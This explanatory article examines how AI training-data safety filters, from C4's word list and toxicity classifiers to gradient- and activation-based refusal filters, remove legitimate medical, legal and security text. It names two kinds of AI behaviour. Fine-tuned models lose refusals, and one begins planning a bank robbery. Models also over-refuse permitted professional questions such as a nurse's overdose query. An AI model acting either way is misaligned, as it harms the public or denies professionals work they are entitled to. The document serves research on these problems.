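# How AI safety filters remove legitimate medical, security and legal training data

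## How safety filters choose training data, and what counts as a wrongful removal

A safety filter is a rule or model that selects examples to remove from an AI system's training data for safety reasons. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to keep out text that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Some filters also remove text that is harmless to read but makes the trained model more likely to answer dangerous requests. Both kinds make mistakes. Specialist data, meaning text written by or for professionals, is at risk because it can share vocabulary with material that developers want to remove. Examples include a paper on nerve-agent poisoning, a report on a software flaw and a judgment in an assault case.

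### Where a filter sits in training

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns by predicting each next word in a huge body of text, mostly web pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model, used about 410 million web documents for the main part of pretraining, even though its model was small. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and it mainly changes the format and tone of the model's answers and which requests it refuses. The dataset often belongs to a customer. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a customer uploads private data to a provider such as OpenAI, which trains and hosts the customised model.

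Developers can filter data before pretraining or before fine-tuning. Pretraining data is raw web text, and only a tiny share of it is harmful. Fine-tuning data ranges from a few thousand to a million question-and-answer pairs, many of which somebody deliberately wrote or paid for. The classifiers that screen a live chatbot's inputs and outputs can also filter training data, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety. Their errors are harder to notice in training data, because a user can complain about a blocked question, but nobody outside the company learns that a document is missing.

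### From score to deletion

The filter first scores every example. The simplest way is to use a word list, as was done for the web corpus C4. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. A classifier, a smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, can recheck the flagged documents or score the whole corpus without a list. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole documents, so a page could lose a passage about inserting a catheter and keep the rest.

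Developers then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes an example. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, chose 0.939 for a filter that the AI company Anthropic tested against text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the documents for the last phase of pretraining. At 0.5, the classifier removed 2.02% of the same documents, and the word list alone removed 9.36%. The classifier scored long texts in chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, so a textbook had more chances to be removed than a news item.

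Some filters remove a fixed share of the data instead of everything above a set score. Zhang and colleagues drop the highest-scoring 20% of a fine-tuning dataset, as do Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) in *Follow the Gradient*. This is convenient because nobody has to decide what a score of 0.7 means, but it deletes a fifth of whatever a customer uploads, even if nothing is wrong with any of it.

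After filtering, the developer either replaces the removed text or trains on less. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment that removed discussion of AI itself, used a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and replaced it with random draws from the remaining text. In one version, O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text roughly level. Reddy and colleagues did not replace what they removed, and added a control in which they deleted a random 20%. The choice of method matters considerably for a specialist field, because random draws restore the volume of text but not the original mix. If a filter has removed a fifth of the medical pages, most of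 the replacements will be about something else.

### Filtering by content and filtering by effect

Filters fall into two kinds, depending on what their scores measure. Content-based filters remove text because of what it says. They include word lists, toxicity classifiers and the language model that Reddy and colleagues used as a judge for comparison. That model graded each example from 0 to 5 for safety, under instructions strict enough to count financial advice without a disclaimer as mildly unsafe.

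A refusal-based filter removes an example if it estimates that training on it would make the model refuse less. Developers build these filters because a model that has learned to turn down harmful requests can start answering them after further training on harmless material. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call the examples responsible "safety-degrading data" and observe that standard toxicity filters cannot be expected to find them, because developers designed those filters to flag clearly harmful content. The refusal-based filter that Reddy and colleagues built compares how each example would change the model's internal settings with how a set of unsafe answers would change them, and removes the examples that would change them in the same direction.

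Reddy and colleagues ran both kinds of filter, a safety judge and a refusal-based filter, on Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Each filter had a removal budget of 20%. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three collections of maths problems, presumably because there was not enough unsafe text to fill the budget. The refusal-based filter removed 7.9% of one collection and 19.4% of another. Reddy and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, while an automated attack tried to break its refusals. For a small Qwen model, the rate was 47.7% with no filtering, 47.3% after the judge's removals and 37% after the refusal-based ones. A provider therefore has a safety reason to use the refusal-based filter, even though the gain comes from deleting text that a reader would find unobjectionable.

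### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate example that a filter removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of all legitimate examples that it removes. Recall is the share of harmful examples that it removes, and precision is the share of removed examples that are harmful. A filter can have both a low false-positive rate and very low precision, and with web text it usually will, because harmful documents are rare.

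In a hypothetical dataset of 1 billion documents, 1 million are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
| All | 10,940,000 | 989,060,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The filter removed 10,940,000 documents, of which 950,000 were harmful and about 10 million were legitimate. Its precision is therefore 8.7%, with more than ten legitimate documents removed for each harmful one. For half of the removed documents to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

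Developers rarely know these figures for their own training data, because they test filters on labelled samples that contain far more harmful text than the web does. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on its test set. Flagging every document in that set would have given a precision of 36%, because that share of the documents was on the target subject. Developers can't assume the same 44% precision on real training data. Harmful documents are scarcer there, which lowers precision, but most web pages are easier to recognise as harmless than the biology papers that filled much of the test set, which raises it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error on the real data because labelling enough of it was too hard, and they concede that their false-positive rates are likely high.

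A filter can also score well in tests but work poorly on real text. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting CBRN content on documents that a language model had written for the test. The best method scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall. When they used it as a second check on real pretraining documents, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons-related questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

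An overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in one field. Suppose 20 million of the legitimate documents in the invented corpus are medical, and the filter wrongly removes 20% of them, or 4 million, because they mention pathogens, poisons and doses. If it also removes about 0.6% of the other 979 million legitimate documents, the overall false-positive rate is still 1%. Medical documents then make up 2% of the legitimate text but 40% of the wrongful removals. A developer could publish the 1% figure in good faith, and a hospital choosing a model could not tell from it that the filter had removed 20% of the legitimate medical documents.

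### An error by which standard?

These calculations assume that somebody has already sorted the legitimate documents from the harmful ones. Much specialist text is hard to sort because it is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, researchers use WMDP, a multiple-choice test, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. One of its questions asks which viral vectors transfer genes most efficiently, and gene therapists need to know this too. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but do not try to resolve it, and they use the test to define what to remove.

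Two Wikipedia pages that their filter deleted show that whether a removal counts as wrongful can depend on the definition. One described a college basketball tournament that the Covid-19 pandemic cut short in 2020, and removing it was a mistake by any definition. The other was a short article on combination antibiotics. The researchers count discussions of antimicrobial resistance among the likely correct removals, so the filter probably worked by their standard, but a doctor would call this removal a false positive.

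The disagreement goes deeper with refusal-based filters because it is no longer about what the example contains. Suppose a hospital's fine-tuning data includes a pharmacist's question about the safe dose of a painkiller for a patient with liver disease, with a direct and correct answer. Removing it is an error if examples are judged by their content, but correct if they are judged by the model's later behaviour and training on such answers makes the model more willing to answer everything. Research by Zhang and colleagues makes this effect plausible. They examined a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on harmless data and found that it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had grown. A clinical answer could add to that tendency even if it contained nothing dangerous.

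The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about every example a filter removes. If a refusal-based filter worked perfectly on a harmless dataset, every removal would be correct by the standard of behaviour but a false positive by the standard of content. Error rates for the two kinds of filter are therefore comparable only if whoever reports them names the standard.

It is easier to check whether an answer is sound than whether it weakens a model's refusals. A pharmacist can judge the painkiller answer by reading it. To learn whether it weakens refusals, someone has to train a model with it and without it, and the effect of a single example would be too small to measure, so researchers test batches instead. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on the 1,000 examples that their method scored highest in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model then answered 47%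 of a set of harmful requests, compared with 26% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from the same dataset. This is good evidence about the batch, but it can't establish that any particular example should have been removed, so it doesn't give a customer a sufficient reason for the deletion of one clinical answer.

### Discarded text, missing knowledge and refusal

Discarded training text, missing knowledge and refusal are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse when a model fails a professional. A developer can discard relevant text and the model may still have the knowledge, and a model can lack the knowledge without refusing to answer.

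Filtering out text does not always remove the knowledge it contains. After Chen and colleagues filtered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material out of the pretraining data, the model's accuracy on the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model retained about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, presumably because related facts remained in documents the filter kept.

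A model that lacks knowledge does not necessarily refuse to answer. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the pretraining data of their test models and then asked them common health questions. The models still answered, but badly. One response began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". To get refusals, the researchers had to fine-tune the models on examples of refusing medical questions.

A model can also refuse a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about an overdose, when no filter has removed any relevant text from its training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to safety fine-tuning, in which the model learns to associate harmless features of harmful examples with refusal. In tests on Llama 2, adding 248 harmless examples built around these features to the fine-tuning data led to far fewer refusals of harmless questions than adding about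 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The pretraining data was the same in both cases.

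## What word lists and toxicity scores removed from medical and legal text

Developers seldom publish the text their filters remove, so outsiders can rarely check it for medical or legal material. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is an exception. Google researchers built it from an April 2019 collection of web pages and used it to train the language model T5. One of their filters was a word list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a version of C4 without that filter and examined the pages the list had removed.

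### A word list for search suggestions

The filter used *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, compiled to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The company acknowledges that the choice is subjective and gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Mistakes matter little there because users can still type a word that isn't suggested.

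The developers of C4 applied the list much more strictly, dropping every page that contained a listed word, regardless of the page's length or how it used the word. "Sex" is on the list, so the rule excludes a guide to sex discrimination at work and a drug trial that reports side effects by sex. T5's vocabulary also came from the filtered text and has no entry for "sex", so the tokenizer splits the word into "s" and "ex".

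The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because they averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. The list is therefore more likely to remove long documents, such as court judgments and medical reviews, whatever their subject.

### What the dropped pages contained

Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 dropped pages into 50 clusters of pages with similar vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but other clusters covered science, medicine and health, law and politics, religion, gaming, and infant care.

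Some of the other 69% of pages were hate speech, which the list was supposed to catch, so that figure is not the filter's error rate. A largely sexual cluster could also contain advice on contraception, and a medical one could contain advertisements for fake pills. Someone would have to read the pages to work out the error rate, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that readers would fully agree on which ones were inappropriate.

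The clusters suggest that the list removed many medical and legal pages. Each page in the sample stands for about 300 dropped pages, so a medical cluster of average size would represent about 600,000. The clusters can't show what share of all medical or legal pages the list removed, because that would require a count of the pages C4 kept.

The researchers read a random sample of 50 dropped pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. By this standard most of the removals were correct, although with so few pages either figure could easily be off by ten points.

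The list also removed some kinds of English far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English. A model trained on tweets might misclassify informal pages with a lot of swearing, which would exaggerate the gap, so these figures are better evidence about writing styles than about who wrote the pages.

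Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text. They argue that the same word can be hateful in one context and harmless in another, and that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), Luccioni and Viviano found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in C4 even after filtering, and recommended more robust filters instead. Both criticisms can be right, since a word list can discard a lot of medical text and still miss much of what it was meant to remove.

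### Toxicity classifiers on court judgments

A toxicity classifier should make fewer of these mistakes, because it scores a whole passage instead of matching single words. One widely used example is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity.

Court judgments are very different from forum comments. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text from 35 sources, and ran toxicity classifiers on sentences from US Supreme Court decisions. They give the scores of four classifiers for a sentence from each of three cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

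| Case | Content of the sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Protection from discrimination is unnecessary for the majority | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | A state law makes interracial marriage a crime | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Black descendants of enslaved people are not citizens | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

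With a threshold of 0.5 and only sentences from each opinion as input, profanity-check and Detoxify would remove *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*. In *Loving*, the court described the ban on interracial marriage in order to strike it down. Henderson and colleagues call *Dred Scott* "the most notoriously racist decision in U.S. history" and suspect that its archaic language makes it harder for the classifiers to recognise.

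They also compared profanity-check with Perspective on Supreme Court sentences from different periods. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was very low, though higher for more recent cases. Two developers trying to remove toxic text could therefore lose quite different parts of the law, depending on which classifier they chose.

Court judgments score as toxic partly because judges have to quote offensive language from the evidence. A court deciding a harassment claim needs to record what the supervisor called the employee, and judges commonly spell out the slurs and obscenities. A ruling on a threat has to establish what the threat was, and a judgment in an abuse case may describe the abuse in detail. When a classifier is trained on forum comments, the examples of such language in its training data come mostly from people who meant it.

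The scores for civil rights cases fit this explanation. The share of sentences that classifiers rated toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when legal segregation was ending in the United States. Henderson and colleagues think many of these cases quoted or mentioned racist laws before striking them down.

Removing a sentence in which a judge quotes a slur is a mistake if toxicity requires an intention to insult, but correct if any profanity counts as toxic. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid judges and lawyers to use openly biased language themselves, so Henderson and colleagues expect slurs in modern legal text to be mainly quotations. If toxicity requires intent, a filter that removes modern judgments because they contain slurs will usually be wrong.

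The scores also depend on how much text the classifier processes at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores fell by about 56 percentage points. The added context may have correctly shown that some sentences were quotations, but scores also fell for plainly toxic passages. A developer who scores long passages might therefore keep a court judgment that a sentence-by-sentence filter would remove, but this wouldn't mean that the classifier had interpreted the judgment more accurately.

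Henderson and colleagues did not count how many judgments each classifier would remove from the whole collection. Their examples make it plausible that filters have discarded important case law, but they can't show how much.

### How courts handle offensive and private material

Henderson and colleagues propose that developers learn from courts, which have long had to publish records containing offensive or private details. Courts usually edit the details and publish the rest. US federal courts, for example, keep dates of birth and account numbers out of public filings and protect the names of children. US courts generally let people who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym. Courts can seal a whole case, but federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record.

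For offensive language, the equivalent rule would be to remove slurs that a writer uses and keep those that a writer quotes. Henderson and colleagues concede that existing filters are not precise enough to do this, and a simple word list would remove both. They also see a possible reason to be stricter than a court, because some language models of the time could process only 512 tokens at once. If a quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn from it as though it were not a quotation. Current models can process much longer passages, so this is less of a concern.

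Developers could also train a filter on decisions courts have already made. Henderson and colleagues tried this with privacy. The US Board of Immigration Appeals replaces some applicants' names with initials, and the researchers trained a small language model to predict from a paragraph whether the board had done so. The model's F1 score was about 80%. When they added a sentence about seeking asylum or surviving torture to unrelated biographies, the model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while a sentence about a criminal offence made it less likely to do so. Federal regulations draw much the same distinction. A model can evidently learn a rule that depends on context, though the researchers did not build a similar filter for offensive language.

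The researchers also found that a filter designed for one profession can fail badly in another. They ran a tool that removes personal details from health records on US government decisions about veterans' benefits and compensation for injured workers, and it flagged virtually every decision. About 99% contained dates, and at least 96% of each agency's decisions named a medical facility. These details may need protection in a patient's file, but a disability ruling is hard to follow without them.

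### Recognising toxic text after filtering it out

Removing toxic text from training data could make a model worse at recognising toxicity. This would matter to a company that moderates online comments and to a lawyer searching thousands of messages for evidence of harassment.

Longpre and colleagues tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They started from a version of C4 without the word list and filtered it with Perspective at five thresholds. They also tried the word list itself, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic text. Before the recognition test, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive language. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text:

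| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxic text | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −3.0% |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −2.9% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −3.3% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.5% |
| Word list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% | Not given |
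| Inverse filter | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +0.7% |

Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Recognition declined only slightly until the strictest setting, which removed 39% of the text. On the hardest test set, the score then fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for the missing text. The word list removed 21% of the text, while the classifier at the 0.7 threshold removed 14% for about the same reduction in toxic output.

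The biomedical results are weak evidence that filtering made the models worse at medicine. Performance did not fall steadily as the filter removed more text. Three of the four question sets covered school science, so they tested little clinical knowledge, and none covered law. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have done worse only because they had less text to learn from.

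An experiment with much smaller models supports that explanation. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the toxic sentences, which made up 3.39% of the training data, slightly reduced performance, and removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced it by a similar amount. But the experiment measured general performance and bias, so it doesn't contradict the finding about recognition.

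Later work supports that finding. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. The models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%. Some of the gain could have come from the extra training text, since the 4chan posts didn't replace any of the C4 text.

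Li, Chen and colleagues also found that toxic training text can make a model easier to control. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output at first. But after the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, those that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than the one that had seen none. They suggest that more examples help a model separate toxicity from other concepts, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. If this holds for larger models, strict filtering before training could make later safety work harder.

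None of this requires developers to train on 4chan in order to keep court judgments. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, another public training corpus, and measured the effect on toxic output:

- Removing court filings, judicial opinions and patents, 9% of the data, increased it by 0.8%.
- Removing biomedical articles, 15% of the data, reduced it by 0.2%.
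- Removing books, 7% of the data, reduced it by 6.2%.

The first two changes are too small to mean much in an experiment with one model per condition. They suggest that discarding legal or medical text would barely reduce a model's toxicity. Doing so could considerably hurt its performance, since removing the biomedical articles lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

Many developers also use quality filters, which favour text that resembles Wikipedia or books and may remove specialist text for reasons unrelated to safety. Longpre and colleagues found that one such filter gave low scores to biomedical articles, academic papers and computer code, and they warn that these filters could remove useful specialist text. Yet models trained on C4 scored up to 6.1% higher on biomedical questions when the filter had been applied. Apparently, a filter can give a field's writing low scores and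 still improve a model's performance in that field, if most of what it removes is junk.

### Datasets that still use these filters

C4 remains in use, and Li, Chen and colleagues chose it as their source of clean text in 2025. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers of mC4, its multilingual successor, used the same word list. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and lists several more recent cases. The developers of the Falcon models used rules and a website blocklist. The developers of Dolma, the open dataset behind the OLMo models, used toxicity classifiers and checked how these performed on different dialects of English. The survey gives only a partial picture of current practice, because it covers reports up to 2024 and many of them,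 including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention any filter for harmful text.

Some developers label suspect text instead of deleting it. Abadji and colleagues did this for OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual web corpus, using a list of adult websites. They checked the first 100 labelled French pages and judged 77 labels correct and 23 wrong. Many educational pages with explicit language were also labelled, but anyone training a medical model can still keep them. The list probably misses a lot of adult content. It labelled fewer than 0.1% of the French pages, and Abadji and colleagues note that other researchers had found a larger proportion of adult content in an earlier version of the corpus.

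Developers can also use a language model to rewrite toxic text. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes how a capable enough general model can do this without special training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) adds a smaller model, trained on toxic text, to steer the rewriting away from toxic words. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences slightly improved performance, while deleting them slightly reduced it. However, rewriting reduced bias much less than deletion did.

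Rewriting is better suited to forum posts than to court judgments, where the exact words can decide the case. If a language model softens the insult in a harassment ruling, the rewritten ruling misstates the evidence, and a model trained on it could learn that courts award damages for mild remarks.

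## Filters that remove examples because they weaken refusals

Developers use refusal-based filters, unlike word lists and toxicity classifiers, to stop harmless fine-tuning data from weakening a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1, a chat model from Meta, how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it started to set out a plan when asked again. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K instead, a set of school maths problems. Nothing in either dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable.

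### Why harmless training data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning might overwrite a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might leave that ability intact but make the model more likely to answer any request.

Zhang and colleagues reached the second explanation from tests on Llama 3 8B. Using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, they identified two directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. One direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other separates answers that comply from answers that refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the activations for harmful requests only slightly along the harmfulness direction but much further along the compliance direction. They tested only one model on a small set of requests, so the result might not hold for other models or requests.

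Cao and colleagues tested the idea far more widely, on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, they trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) on each model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. This was a stricter test than training new probes, which might have found the information even if fine-tuning had rearranged it.

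They took readings at two points. One was the last token of the request, when the model has processed the whole question. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows each request and marks the start of the model's turn. At that point the model computes the first word of its answer. The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests, where 1 means the same separation as before fine-tuning:

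| Fine-tuned versions | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 84 that answered at least 10 points more harmful requests | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| 54 that did not | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as before fine-tuning. In every version, a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. This was true even of a version of Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

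The change appeared just before the answer and was larger in versions that had become more compliant (rank correlation of −0.87). It also varied between requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the median position was 0.39 for harmful requests that a model went on to answer and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the ones it answered were still at 0.95.

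This is strong evidence against the idea that models of this size forget what is harmful, but weaker evidence about what makes them comply. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also trained a probe to detect whether a request was long, which has nothing to do with harm. Its separation just before the answer fell to 0.58 in the versions that weakened and 0.72 in the others, so some of the change at that point happens in any fine-tuning. On requests from sources not used to train the harmfulness probe, the versions that weakened still kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request, compared with 46% just before the answer. The study did not cover larger models or fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

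Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tried to establish the cause by intervening in a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, then replaced its activations at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning as it processed harmful requests. Replacing them at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. They conclude that the final layers control whether the model refuses. But the model computes its next word directly from the final layer's activations, so replacing them all was bound to restore most of the original behaviour, wherever the change began. Cao and colleagues found that the two groups of models diverged much earlier, and by the halfway point in five of the eight.

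Neither study explains why harmless examples have this effect. One plausible reason is that nearly every example in a dataset such as Alpaca shows a request followed immediately by a helpful answer. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, cite research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. If so, a model trained on thousands of these examples may stop beginning its responses with an apology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the cumulative effect of all the examples, with some contributing more than others. The filters described below depend on that difference, since removing examples helps only if some do more damage than the rest.

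### Bi-Anchoring compares gradients

He and colleagues wanted to find which harmless examples weaken refusals most, and hoped that others would use the results to build defences. Their method, Bi-Anchoring, uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training on examples with similar gradients changes the model in much the same way.

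The method needs two small reference sets. He and colleagues used ten harmful requests, paired once with harmful answers and once with safe responses, such as refusals. Each training example then gets a score:

score = *g* · *u* − *g* · *s*

Here *g* is the gradient of the example, and *u* and *s* are the average gradients of the unsafe and safe answers. The dot is the dot product, which is large and positive when two gradients point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. A high score means training on the example would push the model towards the unsafe answers and away from the refusals. A provider would remove the examples with the highest scores.

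The method needed the safe reference set. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by similarity to the unsafe answers alone, a Llama 2 model trained on the 100 examples ranked safest still answered 53.1% of harmful requests. When they used both reference sets, a model trained on the 100 lowest-scoring examples answered 3.8%, compared with 13.0% for one trained on 100 random examples.

Gradients are noisy and slow to compute. Bi-Anchoring uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, on the reasoning that these usually show whether the model is refusing. It can therefore miss anything later in the answer. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, scoring 10,000 examples on one graphics processor took 3.5 hours with Bi-Anchoring, half an hour with DataShield and about ten minutes with LARF.

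Scoring examples by their gradients is no longer prohibitively slow. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model and compress them heavily. They scored all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight processors, without truncating any examples. These scores also worked for filtering the training data of models from other families, so a provider might not have to repeat the scoring for every model it offers.

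### LARF compares internal representations

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF) runs each example through the model and records the activations at a single layer, which serve as the model's internal representation of the example. It does not use gradients.

To choose the layer, Li and colleagues wrote 110 harmless instructions that a cautious model sometimes refuses because they sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill time". They then increased or decreased the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted how many of the instructions the model refused. The layer that changed the count most was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

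The reference sets contain 100 harmful requests, again paired once with harmful answers and once with refusals. The score has the same shape as Bi-Anchoring's:

score = sim(*r*, *u*) − sim(*r*, *s*)

In this formula, *r* is the representation of the training example, taken at the end of its answer. *u* is the average of such representations over the harmful answers, and *s* is the average over the refusals. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. An example with a similarity of 0.58 to the harmful answers and 0.41 to the refusals would score 0.17.

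An example can score highly without sharing a subject with the harmful answers. The two reference sets contain the same requests and differ only in the responses, so subtracting one similarity from the other removes much of what the sets have in common and leaves mostly the difference between answering and refusing. Almost any useful answer is closer to the answers than to the refusals, so in effect the score ranks helpful examples by how little they resemble a refusal.

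An example's subject may still matter somewhat. Li and colleagues drew their harmful requests from 20 categories, including drugs, malware and tailored financial advice, which doctors, security analysts and financial advisers also write about. They acknowledge that the quality of the reference examples limits the filter, and they leave the best choice of examples to future research. A provider could presumably change which professional answers score highly by changing the references, but the published tests do not show how much difference this would make.

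### DataShield measures the shift towards compliance

Zhang and colleagues built the DataShield filter on their finding about compliance. It also uses activations from one layer, but it measures them along a single direction and compares each training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway.

To find the compliance direction, the researchers took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activations over the refusals from the average over the harmful answers. They used the layer where this direction best separated the two kinds of answer, which was the 14th in both Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5. These layers are next to the ones LARF selected by a quite different procedure, which suggests that both methods detect a real feature of the models.

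The score of a training example is:

score = (*h*′ − *h*) · *v*

- *h*′ is the average of the activations over the answer in the dataset.
- *h* is the same average over the answer that the model itself would give to the same request before fine-tuning.
- *v* is the compliance direction, scaled to a length of 1.

Multiplying by *v* projects the activations onto the compliance direction, reducing thousands of numbers to one. The score is the projection of the dataset's answer minus the projection of the model's own answer. A score of zero means the dataset's answer is no more compliant than the model's own. A high score means training on the example would teach the model to comply more.

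Suppose that a poison centre fine-tunes a model on answers its staff have written. One is a long reply to a hospital doctor about treating a paracetamol overdose, covering when to take blood, how to give the antidote and when to call a liver unit. Another is a single line naming the antidote. The figures here are invented, and the provider removes everything that scores above 1.2:

| Answer in the dataset | Its projection | Projection of the model's own answer | Score | Result |
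|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply on treating an overdose | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | Removed |
| One line naming the antidote | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Kept |

The filter removes the answer that the centre would most want the model to learn from. The formula has no term for professional value, such as whether the answer is correct, whether any other example covers the same point, or whether a patient's treatment could depend on it. A long reply with the wrong dose could also score 1.7. Whether the removal is a false positive depends on whether the example is judged by its content or by its effect on the model.

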